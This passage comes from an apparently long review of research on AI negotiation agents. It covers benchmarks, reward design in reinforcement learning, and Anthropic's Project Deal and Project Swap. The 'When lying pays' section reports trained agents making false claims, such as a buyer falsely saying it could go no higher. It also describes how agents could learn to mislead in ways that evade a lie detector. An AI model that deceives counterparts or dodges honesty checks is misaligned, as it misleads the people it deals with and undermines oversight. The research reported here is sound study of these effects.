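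| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus share | Share in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0.699 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 0.721 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.660 | 0.672 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.639 | 0.641 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 0.611 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.601 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Fixed concession, 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
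| Fixed concession, 1% | 92.2% | 0.273 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0.363 |

Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their surplus shares ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Doubao had the highest deal rate overall and the lowest surplus share of those twelve. The margins of error are about ±0.015, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 are too close to rank. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did worse than all three fixed rules. The results cover models available in May 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

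In the no-deal regime, only one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, ever made an agreement, and it did so in fewer than 0.2% of cases. Avoiding a bad deal is relatively easy here because the simulated counterpart never breaks its own limit, so the agent only has to respect its own. Recognising that no deal is possible is harder. Depending on the model, the agent itself ended between 6% and 100% of these negotiations. The rest ended when the counterpart walked out or time ran out.

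The researchers also converted the results into money. Over 192 purchasing scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 made a profit of $68,592 and the best fixed rule made $48,776. In another version, each agent started with $100 and bought from suppliers for 50 periods while paying running costs. The five strongest models finished with $380 to $443 on average. Each agent had only four sessions, and GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in two of them.

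### Informative messages and beliefs that don't improve

Candid and Taciturn counterparts have the same economic settings and differ only in what their messages reveal. The same is true of Expressive and Strategic ones. An agent that used the extra information well would earn more from the counterparts whose messages reveal more.

All 13 models earned less from counterparts that sent friendly or pressing messages. The loss was about 1 percentage point of the surplus for GPT-5.4 and 6 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressing messages unsettled them.

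All 13 models show the loss, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers drew stances and urgencies separately for each family, and every model faced the same draws. If the informative families happened to get tougher counterparts, all the models would have done worse. The margins of error for individual models account for this kind of luck, and they exclude zero for nine of the 13. The loss is therefore probably real for most models, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers could test it by giving conciliatory sellers hostile messages and aggressive sellers friendly ones, without changing their prices.

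For every model except GPT-4o-mini, the average error in estimating the hidden facts stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, mostly because of poor guesses about stance. This may be partly a selection effect, since easy negotiations end early and the later averages cover only the difficult ones. Accurate estimates also didn't guarantee good results. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates, but eight other models had a higher surplus share.

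### Inference, uncertainty and control

Because the counterpart's rules are known, the researchers could compute a policy that earns close to the highest possible average payoff against it. The calculation works backwards from the last round, weighting each combination of limit, urgency and stance by its probability given what the counterpart has done so far. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76.3% of what this policy would have. Claude's share of the surplus was 69.4%, which implies that the policy would take roughly 90%.

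To find out why agents fall short, Zhang and colleagues compared average earnings *U* under four conditions:

1. The agent plays as usual.
2. In each round, the agent also gets the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance.
3. The agent learns the actual limit, urgency and stance.
4. The optimal policy plays instead of the agent.

The gap between the agent and the optimal policy then splits into three parts:

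*U*₄ − *U*₁ = (*U*₂ − *U*₁) + (*U*₃ − *U*₂) + (*U*₄ − *U*₃)

The paper calls these inference, uncertainty and control. Inference is the gain from correcting the agent's beliefs, uncertainty is the further gain from telling it the facts, and control is the gap that remains once it knows them. The table gives each as a percentage of the model's total gap. Three entries (the last figure for Claude Opus 4.7 and for Grok 4.20, and the middle one for GPT-4o-mini) were worked out from the other figures in their row, since each row adds up to 100%.

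| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 earns $10 less per negotiation than the optimal policy. Giving it the correct probabilities would raise its earnings by $1.80, and giving it the actual facts would add another $5.30. It would still fall $2.90 short, even though it had all the information about the counterpart except the formulas.

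If the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 is also $10, giving the agent the correct probabilities adds only 10 cents. Giving it the facts then adds $13, so it finishes $3.10 ahead of the optimal policy. A component above 100% therefore means that a single step gained more than the whole gap, and a negative control component means that the informed agent beat the optimal policy. A negative inference component, like GPT-4o-mini's, means that the agent did worse with correct beliefs than with its own.

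An agent can beat an optimal policy for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues point out that they computed the policy on a coarse grid of possible values, so it is only approximately optimal. The policy also never learns the hidden facts and has to work from probabilities, while an agent that knows the seller's limit is $40 can offer $41 and wait.

This makes the uncertainty component easy to misread. The optimal policy faces the same uncertainty as the agent, so uncertainty alone can't explain why the agent earns less. The 130% shows that Claude Opus 4.7 plays very well when it knows the facts. Comparing conditions 2 and 4 is more useful, because there the agent and the policy have much the same information. For Claude Opus 4.7, 99% of the gap remains between those two conditions, so almost all of its shortfall comes from how it acts on probabilities rather than from getting them wrong. Measuring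 the informed agent against an optimal policy that also knows the facts could make the control component cleaner.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study of car purchases, found a similar gap between knowing and acting. Sellers that knew the buyer's priorities tended to satisfy them without asking for enough in return, and the buyer's result improved rather than their own. The main runs used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition.

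Agents then had to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer. Their offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The deals depended more on the first price mentioned than on what the two sides valued. Both sides in this study were language models, so the informed seller may also have changed how the buyer behaved, a problem that a fixed simulator avoids.

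### What the simulator can't reward

In the simulator's formulas, the counterpart's decisions depend on its hidden facts, the round, the prices and chance, but not on the agent's messages. Zhang and colleagues write that messages may influence the counterpart through the part of the simulator that chooses tone and posture, but that part's equations don't include them either. GPT-5.2 does receive a short summary of the conversation, so an agent's message might affect how the counterpart words its reply.

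Persuasive arguments and careless talk therefore have no effect on an agent's result in this test. A buyer that announced "I can pay up to $65" would get the same prices as one that kept quiet, whereas a person or another language model would probably take advantage of that. The test measures how well an agent reads messages and sets prices, not how well it uses language to influence others.

The agents' reported beliefs, like the private notes in Davidson and colleagues' test, may not be the ones that guided their offers. This weakens the finding about beliefs over time more than it weakens the split into three components, which relies on earnings, not reported beliefs.

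Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal policy is optimal only against this simulator, and they don't claim it is the best way to negotiate with people. They based the components of the formulas on research into opening offers, concessions and deadlines, but they didn't estimate the numbers from real negotiations. If people reward concessions more often than the simulated counterparts do, an agent could lose points here for behaviour that would work well with people.

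*When LLM Agents Negotiate* instead compares 9,840 negotiations between language models with a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best response to the other's. This comparison needs no invented rules for how a counterpart behaves, but it assumes that both sides play the equilibrium. If the counterpart departs from the equilibrium, an agent might do better by departing from it too.

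To show that their results don't depend on made-up prices, Zhang and colleagues built a second version from the price histories of 831 Amazon products and ran eleven of the models on it. The two rankings were very similar (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 means the same order), with Claude Opus 4.6 again first and GPT-4o-mini last. The loss from informative messages shrank for every model and disappeared for three. The researchers suggest that a product's usual price gave agents a more reliable guide than the counterpart's tone.

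This answers the objection about prices well, but not the one about behaviour, because the Amazon version keeps the same formulas for the counterpart. The new prices also make the chance of acceptance depend much less on the offer. The acceptance formula divides the seller's margin by the whole range of allowed prices, and in the Amazon version the typical ZOPA covers only 1.3% of that range. Moving an offer from the seller's limit to the buyer's limit therefore raises the chance of acceptance by at most 2 percentage points, compared with up to about 35 points in the original version. A buyer gains almost nothing by being generous, which is unlike how people buy and sell on Amazon. Tests against people would be a better check, and the paper lists them as a next step.

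### A seller who never asks for more

*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) also uses a simulated counterpart with hidden facts. The agent sells a package of optional extras for a Mercedes, such as leather seats and better headlights. It sees the package's list price, its cost to the seller (half the list price) and a rough profile of the buyer, including age, income and household. It doesn't see what the buyer would pay. The two negotiate for up to five rounds. Each seller faces the same 7,500 buyers.

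| Seller | Deal rate | Average profit | Profit per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | 72.7% | $14,774 | $20,328 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 | $6,816 |
| Random offers | 57.7% | $6,572 | $11,392 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | $5,988 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | $4,514 | $4,514 |

The three language models closed almost every sale, but two of them made less money than a program choosing prices at random. They nearly always closed in the first round. Kimi K2.6 did so all 7,500 times, so it never tested whether a buyer would have paid more. A prompt that explained the situation in more detail made DeepSeek V4 Flash even more cautious, and its average profit fell to $4,143.

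The concession rule opens at 2.2 times the list price and comes down in steps to 1.1 times. Its success reflects how the buyers behave as much as how the models negotiate. If every option is equally likely, the average package lists at about $13,700 and costs the seller about $6,850. On that assumption, DeepSeek V4 Flash's profit per deal corresponds to charging almost exactly the list price, and the concession rule's profit corresponds to charging about twice that. Real buyers who know the list price would rarely pay double, so a model that charges the list price is behaving sensibly by ordinary standards.

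The models could still have discovered how generous these buyers were by opening high and seeing what happened. They had five rounds and were told not to aim only for immediate acceptance. The result is good evidence that they didn't explore, but weaker evidence that they would price badly in a real showroom. Lei likewise cautions that the results don't show that language models are poor at pricing in general.

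The reasoning settings may also matter. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.6 both got about 60% of the surplus in Zhang and colleagues' test, which used as much reasoning as each model supported. Lei switched reasoning off for the main runs. In a small trial with reasoning on, all 100 negotiations using DeepSeek V4 Pro also ended in the first round, so reasoning alone may not explain the difference. Lei's design can't show what does, because it has no optimal policy to compare with and no condition in which the seller learns what the buyer would pay.

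### Thirty-five separate tasks

An earlier way to find an agent's weaknesses was to test each skill separately. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) turned four collections of negotiations between people, including Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, into 35 tasks. Some tasks come before the talks begin, such as working out the most points a player could get. Others come during the talks, such as labelling a message as a proposal, inferring which item the partner wants most or writing the next reply. The rest come at the end and cover the final deal and how satisfied the players were.

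GPT-4 was the best model overall. It correctly answered 81% of the questions about the starting situation, although a simple program could have read all those answers from the prompt. Its accuracy fell to 65.3% on questions about the final deal. In Deal or No Deal, five experts rated the strategy of its replies at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for human replies. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method's strengths and weaknesses don't depend on the model.

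Its main weakness is that it doesn't show how much each mistake would affect the outcome of a negotiation. A model that misjudges its partner's priorities 30% of the time might do much worse as a result or hardly any worse, depending on what it does next. Mistakes by Kwon and colleagues' models had no later effects, because each task started afresh from a conversation between other people. Zhang and colleagues' interventions measure the effect directly and show that it can be small. Correcting Claude Opus 4.7's beliefs closed only 1% of its gap.

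The 35 tasks use messages that people wrote to each other, and some tasks ask about the players' feelings. When Kwon and colleagues had GPT-4 predict how much a player's partner liked them, its answers correlated with the partner's own rating at only 0.39. It often predicted a neutral or slightly favourable opinion when the partner had liked the player a lot. The simulated counterparts have no opinion of the agent, so an agent that got the best price by annoying people would not be penalised in either simulator.

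## What agents learn when trained on the score

If a negotiation score measures skill, an agent trained to raise its score should also do better against opponents and in tasks that were not part of its training. That did not happen in 2017, when reinforcement learning raised an agent's score against a fixed program but not against people. Researchers have since trained much larger models the same way, with more varied results.

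### Comparing attempts at the same scenario

In recent experiments, the reward for a negotiation is often the agent's surplus share, with zero for no deal. The same share can be a good result against one counterpart and a poor one against another. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common training method, gets round this by having the model negotiate the same scenario several times and comparing the attempts:

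*A* = (*R* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here *R* is the reward for one attempt and *A* is its advantage. Suppose a buyer makes four attempts at one scenario. Three end in deals that give it 60%, 40% and 20% of the surplus, and one ends without a deal. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes everything the buyer wrote in the first two attempts more likely and everything in the other two less likely. As in 2017, the procedure doesn't identify which words earned the points. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that scenario.

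Most versions also limit how much one update can change the model and penalise it for moving far from where it started, which helps prevent language drift.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Bergemann and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in the same price game as their tournament. In the first stage, the models learned to imitate selected transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. In the second, they practised against GPT-4.1 using GRPO, with eight attempts at each scenario. The researchers tested every stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not met in training. These are some of the results against GPT-4.1:

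| Model and measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller: deal rate | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller: surplus share | 39.4% | 51–68% | 40.2% |
| 8B buyer: surplus share | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B seller: sales below its limit when the ZOPA was empty | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

The range in the second row covers imitation-trained sellers of both sizes, at all price levels and against both opponents.

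Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases and usually lowered the deal rate. But the 8B buyer had bargained so badly at first that imitation also raised its deal rate, from 53.5% to 69.8%. The gains also appeared against o3-mini, where the 8B buyer's surplus share rose from 11.2% to 36.1%. Reinforcement learning then reversed most of these changes. Deal rates recovered, and surplus shares fell to about where they had started.

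Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. The agent earns up to 0.5 points each for writing commands in the right format, writing commands that run, and being consistent (for example, not accepting terms worse than ones it has already rejected). The reward also includes the agent's share of the surplus, which counts as zero both when there is no deal and when the agent accepts a loss.

Suppose a seller's limit is $100 and the buyer will pay at most $90. A seller that correctly refuses gets 1.5 points, and so does one that accepts $85 and loses $15. If three of eight attempts end in such a loss and five in a refusal, all eight advantages are zero, so training does nothing to discourage the losses.

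In a second scenario, the buyer would pay up to $150. Five attempts close at $110, for 1.7 points each, and three end without a deal, for 1.5 each. The deals get an advantage of 0.77 and the refusals −1.29. Training therefore encourages closing in scenarios like this one, and the other kind of scenario does nothing to counteract that. Bergemann and colleagues propose a penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit. In the first scenario, even a penalty of 0.05 points would give the refusals an advantage of 0.77 and the losing deals −1.29, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group.

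This explains well why the 8B seller went back to selling below its limit, but it explains the fall in surplus share less well. Averaged over many negotiations, the last part of the reward equals the deal rate times the surplus share, so training should reduce the share only when extra deals make up for it. They did for the 14B seller, whose product was at most 0.34 after imitation and 0.40 after reinforcement learning. The 8B buyer's product was 0.28 after imitation. After reinforcement learning its share was 20.4%, so the product could not have exceeded 0.20 even if the buyer had closed every deal. Reinforcement learning lowered the quantity that the reward was supposed to raise, so something else in this buyer's training probably went wrong as well.

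### A small buyer that outscored much larger models

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also from April 2026, uses a reward that does separate a refusal from a bad deal. The buyer gets

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is its budget, *C* the seller's cost and *P* the price. No deal earns 0. Merely offering more than the budget, or breaking the required format, ends the negotiation with −1.

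The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy Amazon products from a fixed copy of the untrained model. A program stopped the seller from going below its cost. Over 60 rounds of training, each with 512 negotiations, the buyer's behaviour went through four stages:

1. **Rounds 0–12.** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower, and its share rose.
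2. **Rounds 12–20.** It opened so low that sellers often refused to deal, and the deal rate reached its lowest point.
3. **Rounds 20–30.** It raised its opening offers a little and deals recovered.
4. **Rounds 30–60.** Its openings fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90% and the conversations grew longer.

In one example, a bottle of cologne had a list price of $70 and had cost the seller $23.24. The buyer's budget was $56. The untrained model offered $50, then told the seller that $56 was its maximum, and paid $56. The trained model offered $10, $25 and then $30, adding "I can go no higher", and bought the cologne for $30.

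On 128 new products, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.77, up from 0.01 before training. Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, scored 0.34. The table shows how the trained buyer and GPT-5.4, the strongest untrained buyer, did against five sellers. The last three sellers are versions of the training seller with an added instruction to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything.

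| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Trained buyer: deal rate | GPT-5.4: reward | GPT-5.4: deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.77 | 92% | 0.40 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.18 | 91% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 77% | 0.38 | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 73% | 0.23 | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 40% | 0.03 | 7% |

The GPT-5.4 figures for the insulting and unyielding sellers come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives lower ones, 0.13 and 0.00.

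### Bargaining skill or a good fit to the game

The researchers conclude that the buyer learned strategies that transfer, and the results against GPT-5.4 support this. The buyer had not faced that seller in training, yet it earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as the buyer against a copy of itself. The untrained buyer exceeded its budget in 32% of negotiations with GPT-5.4, losing a full point each time, and the trained buyer never did. This change accounts for nearly half of its improvement against this seller. Staying within budget is a useful skill, although a simple program could enforce the limit.

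There is also evidence that what the buyer learned was specific to the game it practised. When the seller changed, its reward fell by almost half and it lost a quarter of the possible deals. The three hostile sellers test how it handles a change of manner more than a new opponent, because they ran on the same model it had trained against. That model could be easy to push. In the cologne example, the seller answered the first offer by saying it couldn't go below $30, when the buyer had $56 to spend. The study also covers only one-off purchases where price is the only thing to settle, and opening very low is usually good advice in those. Testing a scripted buyer that opened at a fifth of its budget and conceded in steps would show how much of the score a buyer can get by following that advice alone, but all the comparison buyers were language models.

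The researchers attribute the results of the last stage of training to increasingly sophisticated persuasion. But they never varied the buyer's words separately from its offers, so the longer conversations may only reflect smaller concessions. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found in *Used Car Salesbots?* that words mattered little in a similar case. After they trained a Qwen3-8B model to bargain, its messages in a sample negotiation were almost the same bland pleasantries as before, and only its offers were more aggressive.

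In October 2026, Tabacof and Joglekar published a more demanding test of transfer, *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers of contracts with 7 to 10 issues, using two GPT models as buyers, then tested them against Claude Sonnet 5 and a newer GPT model. On a scale from −0.3 (no deal) to 1, training raised scores by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, raised the gain for the second-smallest model from 0.023 to 0.089. Some skill therefore carried over to new buyers. In a used-car sale, a kind of deal left out of training, only two of the eight trained sellers clearly improved, though that test was small.

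Model size also still mattered after training. The smallest model scored 0.46 even at the tripled rate, below the 0.525 of an untrained model with 12 billion parameters. The April study couldn't show this because it compared only one trained model with larger untrained ones.

The same experiment shows that the payoff an agent is trained on determines little about what it learns. At the standard learning rate, about 90% of the two larger sellers' gain came from the buyer's payoff, so they had learned to claim value. At the tripled rate, the buyer's losses accounted for only about half of the gain, and the joint payoff rose. The reward was the same at both rates, and the sellers' scores were close (at the largest size, the difference was within chance).

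An average score can also hide a poor fit. When Tabacof and Joglekar raised the learning rate tenfold for the smallest model, its average score rose by 0.05, but most of the gain came from negotiations with the GPT buyer, which was related to the models it had practised with. Fragments of computer code appeared in 92% of its messages.

### A score fitted to human preferences

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (February 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that profit may not be what people want from a negotiator. It introduces AgoraBench, a set of simulated purchases of nine kinds of product, from cameras to wine. The settings include a monopoly, payment by instalments, a seller with a bad reputation, and a choice of four similar products. The agents may deceive each other in every setting except the simplest.

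The buyer's score, MERIT, is

1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

Consumer surplus (CS) is the buyer's share of the surplus. Negotiation power (NP) is how far the price fell from the seller's first demand, as a fraction of the gap between that demand and the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio (AR) measures how similar the purchase is to the item the buyer wanted. To set the weights, the researchers surveyed 180 people, who read pairs of negotiations and chose the better one. MERIT scored 0.80 at predicting their choices and profit alone scored 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

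MERIT's main improvement is its third term, AR. A buyer that gets a bargain on the wrong camera may make a high profit but leave its user unhappy. When only one product is for sale, however, AR is always 1 and the other two terms depend only on the price. For any given item, MERIT then ranks completed deals in the same order as profit does, and differs only in how it compares a deal with no deal.

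Suppose a seller paid $400 for a camera and asks $550, and the buyer would pay at most $500. Under MERIT, a price of $450 scores 2.20 out of 3. A price of $500, which leaves the buyer no better off than without the camera, still scores 1.40, and no deal scores 0. Even $520, which is over the buyer's limit, would score more than 1. A buyer trained on MERIT without a separate penalty would therefore learn to accept a loss rather than walk away, which is worse than the problem that Bergemann and colleagues found. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) also gives 0 for no agreement and has a language model score any agreement from 0 to 5, so a refusal can never score higher than a deal there either.

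The researchers assumed the zero for failed talks rather than deriving it from the survey. Other parts of the score also rest on judgement. NP gives the buyer credit when the seller opens with an inflated price. AR uses a language model to compare product names, and no substitute in the data scores below 0.56, so buying the wrong product still earns more than half of the AR term. The people surveyed judged other people's purchases and had no money of their own at stake.

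The choice of score can reverse a ranking. The researchers compared three ways of running each buyer: an ordinary prompt, a fixed schedule of rising offers, and a prompt containing the MERIT formula. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the buyer on the fixed schedule earned an average profit of $40.60 and closed 67% of deals. The buyer with the MERIT prompt earned $19.60 and closed nearly all of them. Their MERIT scores were almost equal, at 1.86 and 1.78. With GPT-5.1, the buyer with the ordinary prompt had a higher MERIT score than the one on the fixed schedule (1.85 to 1.42) but earned less ($22.50 to $25.10). Someone who needs a camera this week might prefer the buyer with the higher MERIT score, while a dealer who buys hundreds of cameras would probably prefer the more profitable one.

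The researchers also trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to imitate the negotiations that people had preferred. Against a seller it had not trained with, its MERIT score stayed at 1.33 when one product was for sale but rose from 0.99 to 1.46 when there were four, mostly because it closed more deals.

### When stubbornness pays

When failing to reach a deal scores zero, an agent that holds out for a larger share is gambling that its counterpart will accept. Demanding 80% of the surplus scores higher on average than a guaranteed even split if the counterpart accepts more than 62.5% of the time. The 2017 and 2018 agents trained against partners that gave in often enough for stubbornness to raise the average score, but people did not give in that often.

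Tabacof and Joglekar deducted 0.3 when talks ended without a deal. With that penalty, the 80% demand is worthwhile only if the counterpart accepts it at least 73% of the time. But the penalty also makes even the worst possible contract score higher than no deal. That suits their game, because the seller has no alternative. In a game where some talks should fail, it would train agents to accept deals that leave them worse off than no deal.

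When both sides train on their own payoffs, stubbornness can hurt them both. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play buyer and seller against itself. After training, it closed fewer deals, and the joint surplus fell by up to 14 percentage points in some conditions.

### When lying pays

A lie raises an agent's payoff if the counterpart believes it, concedes because of it and can't punish it later. The trained buyer falsely claimed that it could go no higher than $30, and the seller accepted on the next turn. The reward depended only on the price, so training reinforced the false claim along with the offer, whether or not the claim had helped.

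Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured this side effect. They trained Qwen3-8B as buyer or seller, with a reward based on its own profit and not on honesty, and had GPT-5.2 rate its honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully open). Training the buyer moved prices in its favour by 45% of the available surplus and lowered its honesty rating by 0.35 points. Training the seller lowered its rating by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price exceeded what the item was worth to the untrained buyer.

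That the two changes came together doesn't show that the lies earned the money, since the tougher offers alone may have moved the price. Other results suggest that lying often gains little:

- Before any training, when only one side knew the other's limit, that side made misleading claims and still got less than half of the surplus, with all five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested.
- In *Evolving Deception* (2026), giving bidding agents permission to deceive made them lie more in single-turn bids without winning more often.
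- The MERIT study reports that allowing deception raised deal rates by about 11 percentage points. But this seems to compare markets with one product to markets with four. With one product in both cases, the average deal rate was 78.4% without deception and 78.6% with it.

Training on outcomes does not always increase lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear rise in deception from an outcome reward. Combining that reward with fine-tuning aimed at honesty reduced the deception rate from 51% to 40%.

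Researchers could also deduct points for each lie they detect. If a lie earns 0.10 on average and a detector catches half of all lies, the deduction must exceed 0.20 to make lying unprofitable. The agent may then learn to mislead in ways the detector misses, such as by making statements that are technically true but misleading.

When a buyer and seller deal repeatedly, a lie can lose the seller future business even without a detector. Suppose a lie gains the seller $10 now, there is a 10% chance that the buyer finds out and never returns, and each future deal is worth $20 to the seller. If each deal has a 90% chance of leading to another, the future business is worth $180, so the lie costs the seller $18 on average, more than it gains. If the chance is only 50%, the future business is worth $20 and the lie costs $2 on average, so the seller profits from lying. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues'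 experiments, the agents remembered nothing from one negotiation to the next, so a lie could not lose them later business.

This protection works best against lies that the other side eventually discovers, such as a false claim about a camera's condition. Even a long relationship might not discourage a bluff about one's limit, because the other side may never find out. The cologne seller, for example, would never learn that the buyer had $56.

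## Agents that negotiate for real people

In the games researchers use for testing and training, they usually tell the agent what each outcome is worth. The cologne buyer had a budget of $56, and each player in Deal or No Deal had a list of values that added up to 10. A person who asks an agent to sell an old bicycle has no such list. They may have a rough minimum price in mind but might take less from someone who can collect it today. They have probably never thought about what they would pay for a colleague's guitar.

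An agent that negotiates for a real person has to learn what that person wants before it can bargain on their behalf. The result is also hard to score, because the surplus depends on what the deal is worth to each party, and nobody has measured that. Researchers can see whether the parties agreed and at what price.

### Two ways to let a client down

Suppose an agent is trading for a book on behalf of a reader who would value a history at 9, a novel at 6 and a cookbook at 2. The agent wrongly believes that she would like the novel best. If it bargains perfectly, it gets her the novel, and she loses 3 points compared with the history. If it bargains badly and comes back with the cookbook, she loses another 4. In general,

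best result − actual result = (best result − *E*) + (*E* − actual result)

where the reader's true preferences determine every value, and *E* is what a perfect bargainer would have got her while holding the agent's mistaken beliefs. The first part is the cost of misunderstanding the person and the second is the cost of poor bargaining.

A benchmark that tells the agent how much each outcome is worth doesn't test whether the agent can find out what a person wants. Its score may measure bargaining well but still poorly predict how much the agent would help a particular person.

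### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes what happened when 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each volunteer got $100 to spend and talked with Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then advertised items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.

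Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same people. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants exchanged the goods.

Random assignment matters because people with attractive belongings or sensible instructions would do well with any agent. If participants had picked their own models, the most eager traders might have picked Opus, and their advantages would have looked like the model's. Assigning models by coin toss tends to balance out such differences. Some people also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare their results with each model.

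The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
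| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price estimates compare sales of the same item in different markets. For example, one buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. The average price across all the markets was $20.05, so each price effect is about an eighth of the average price.

Participants were randomly assigned a model, but the deals that took place were not random. Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities, in which case the figures overstate its effect on price. Finding an eager buyer is useful to a seller, but it is a different skill from bargaining.

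The plain averages are less reliable than these estimates. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of changing the buyer's model, and much of it may be because the two groups of deals involved different items.

### What a higher price is worth

A price only divides the joint surplus, so the price effects are evidence that Opus claimed more value, but not that it created any. The buyer and seller effects also nearly cancel out, since these estimates imply that the average price would rise by only 23 cents if both sides switched from Haiku to Opus.

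Extra deals could increase the joint surplus if both sides wanted them. But the figure of 2.07 is also a relative advantage, because agents in the mixed markets competed for the same goods. When an Opus agent bought a lamp, a Haiku agent could no longer buy it. If Opus mainly created deals that would not otherwise have happened, the all-Opus markets should have had more deals in total than the mixed ones. The real market, which was all Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199. One of those three was also all Opus, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that stronger agents increased the total number of deals.

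A completed deal can also be worthless. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well but didn't know about the first snowboard. A count of completed deals would include this purchase as a success, and a low price would have made it look even better.

### Asking the agent to be aggressive

Some participants wanted their agents to be friendly, and others told them to haggle hard and start with very low offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices. Aggressive sellers' goods sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for asking prices reduced the difference to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also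 be chance.

Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The data are too imprecise to establish this for buyers. The 56-cent difference has a *p*-value of 0.778, which implies a margin of error of roughly $3.90 either way. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers more than $3, which is more than the $2.45 they saved by having Opus. The participants also chose their own instructions, so those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results.

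### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books, which let the researchers partly check the first skill, learning what the person wants.

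The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their participants did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent got about 27 right, while guessing would get 22 or 23. On the usual scale for comparing rankings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the agents scored 0.22. Anthropic considers this result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It may be, because people who ranked the same books again a week later might not fully agree with their first ranking. Asking participants to repeat the ranking would show how high an agent could reasonably score.

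The measure also treats every pair as equally important. Swapping a person's ninth and tenth choices makes no difference if the agent gets them one of their favourites, but a mistake about their top two could matter.

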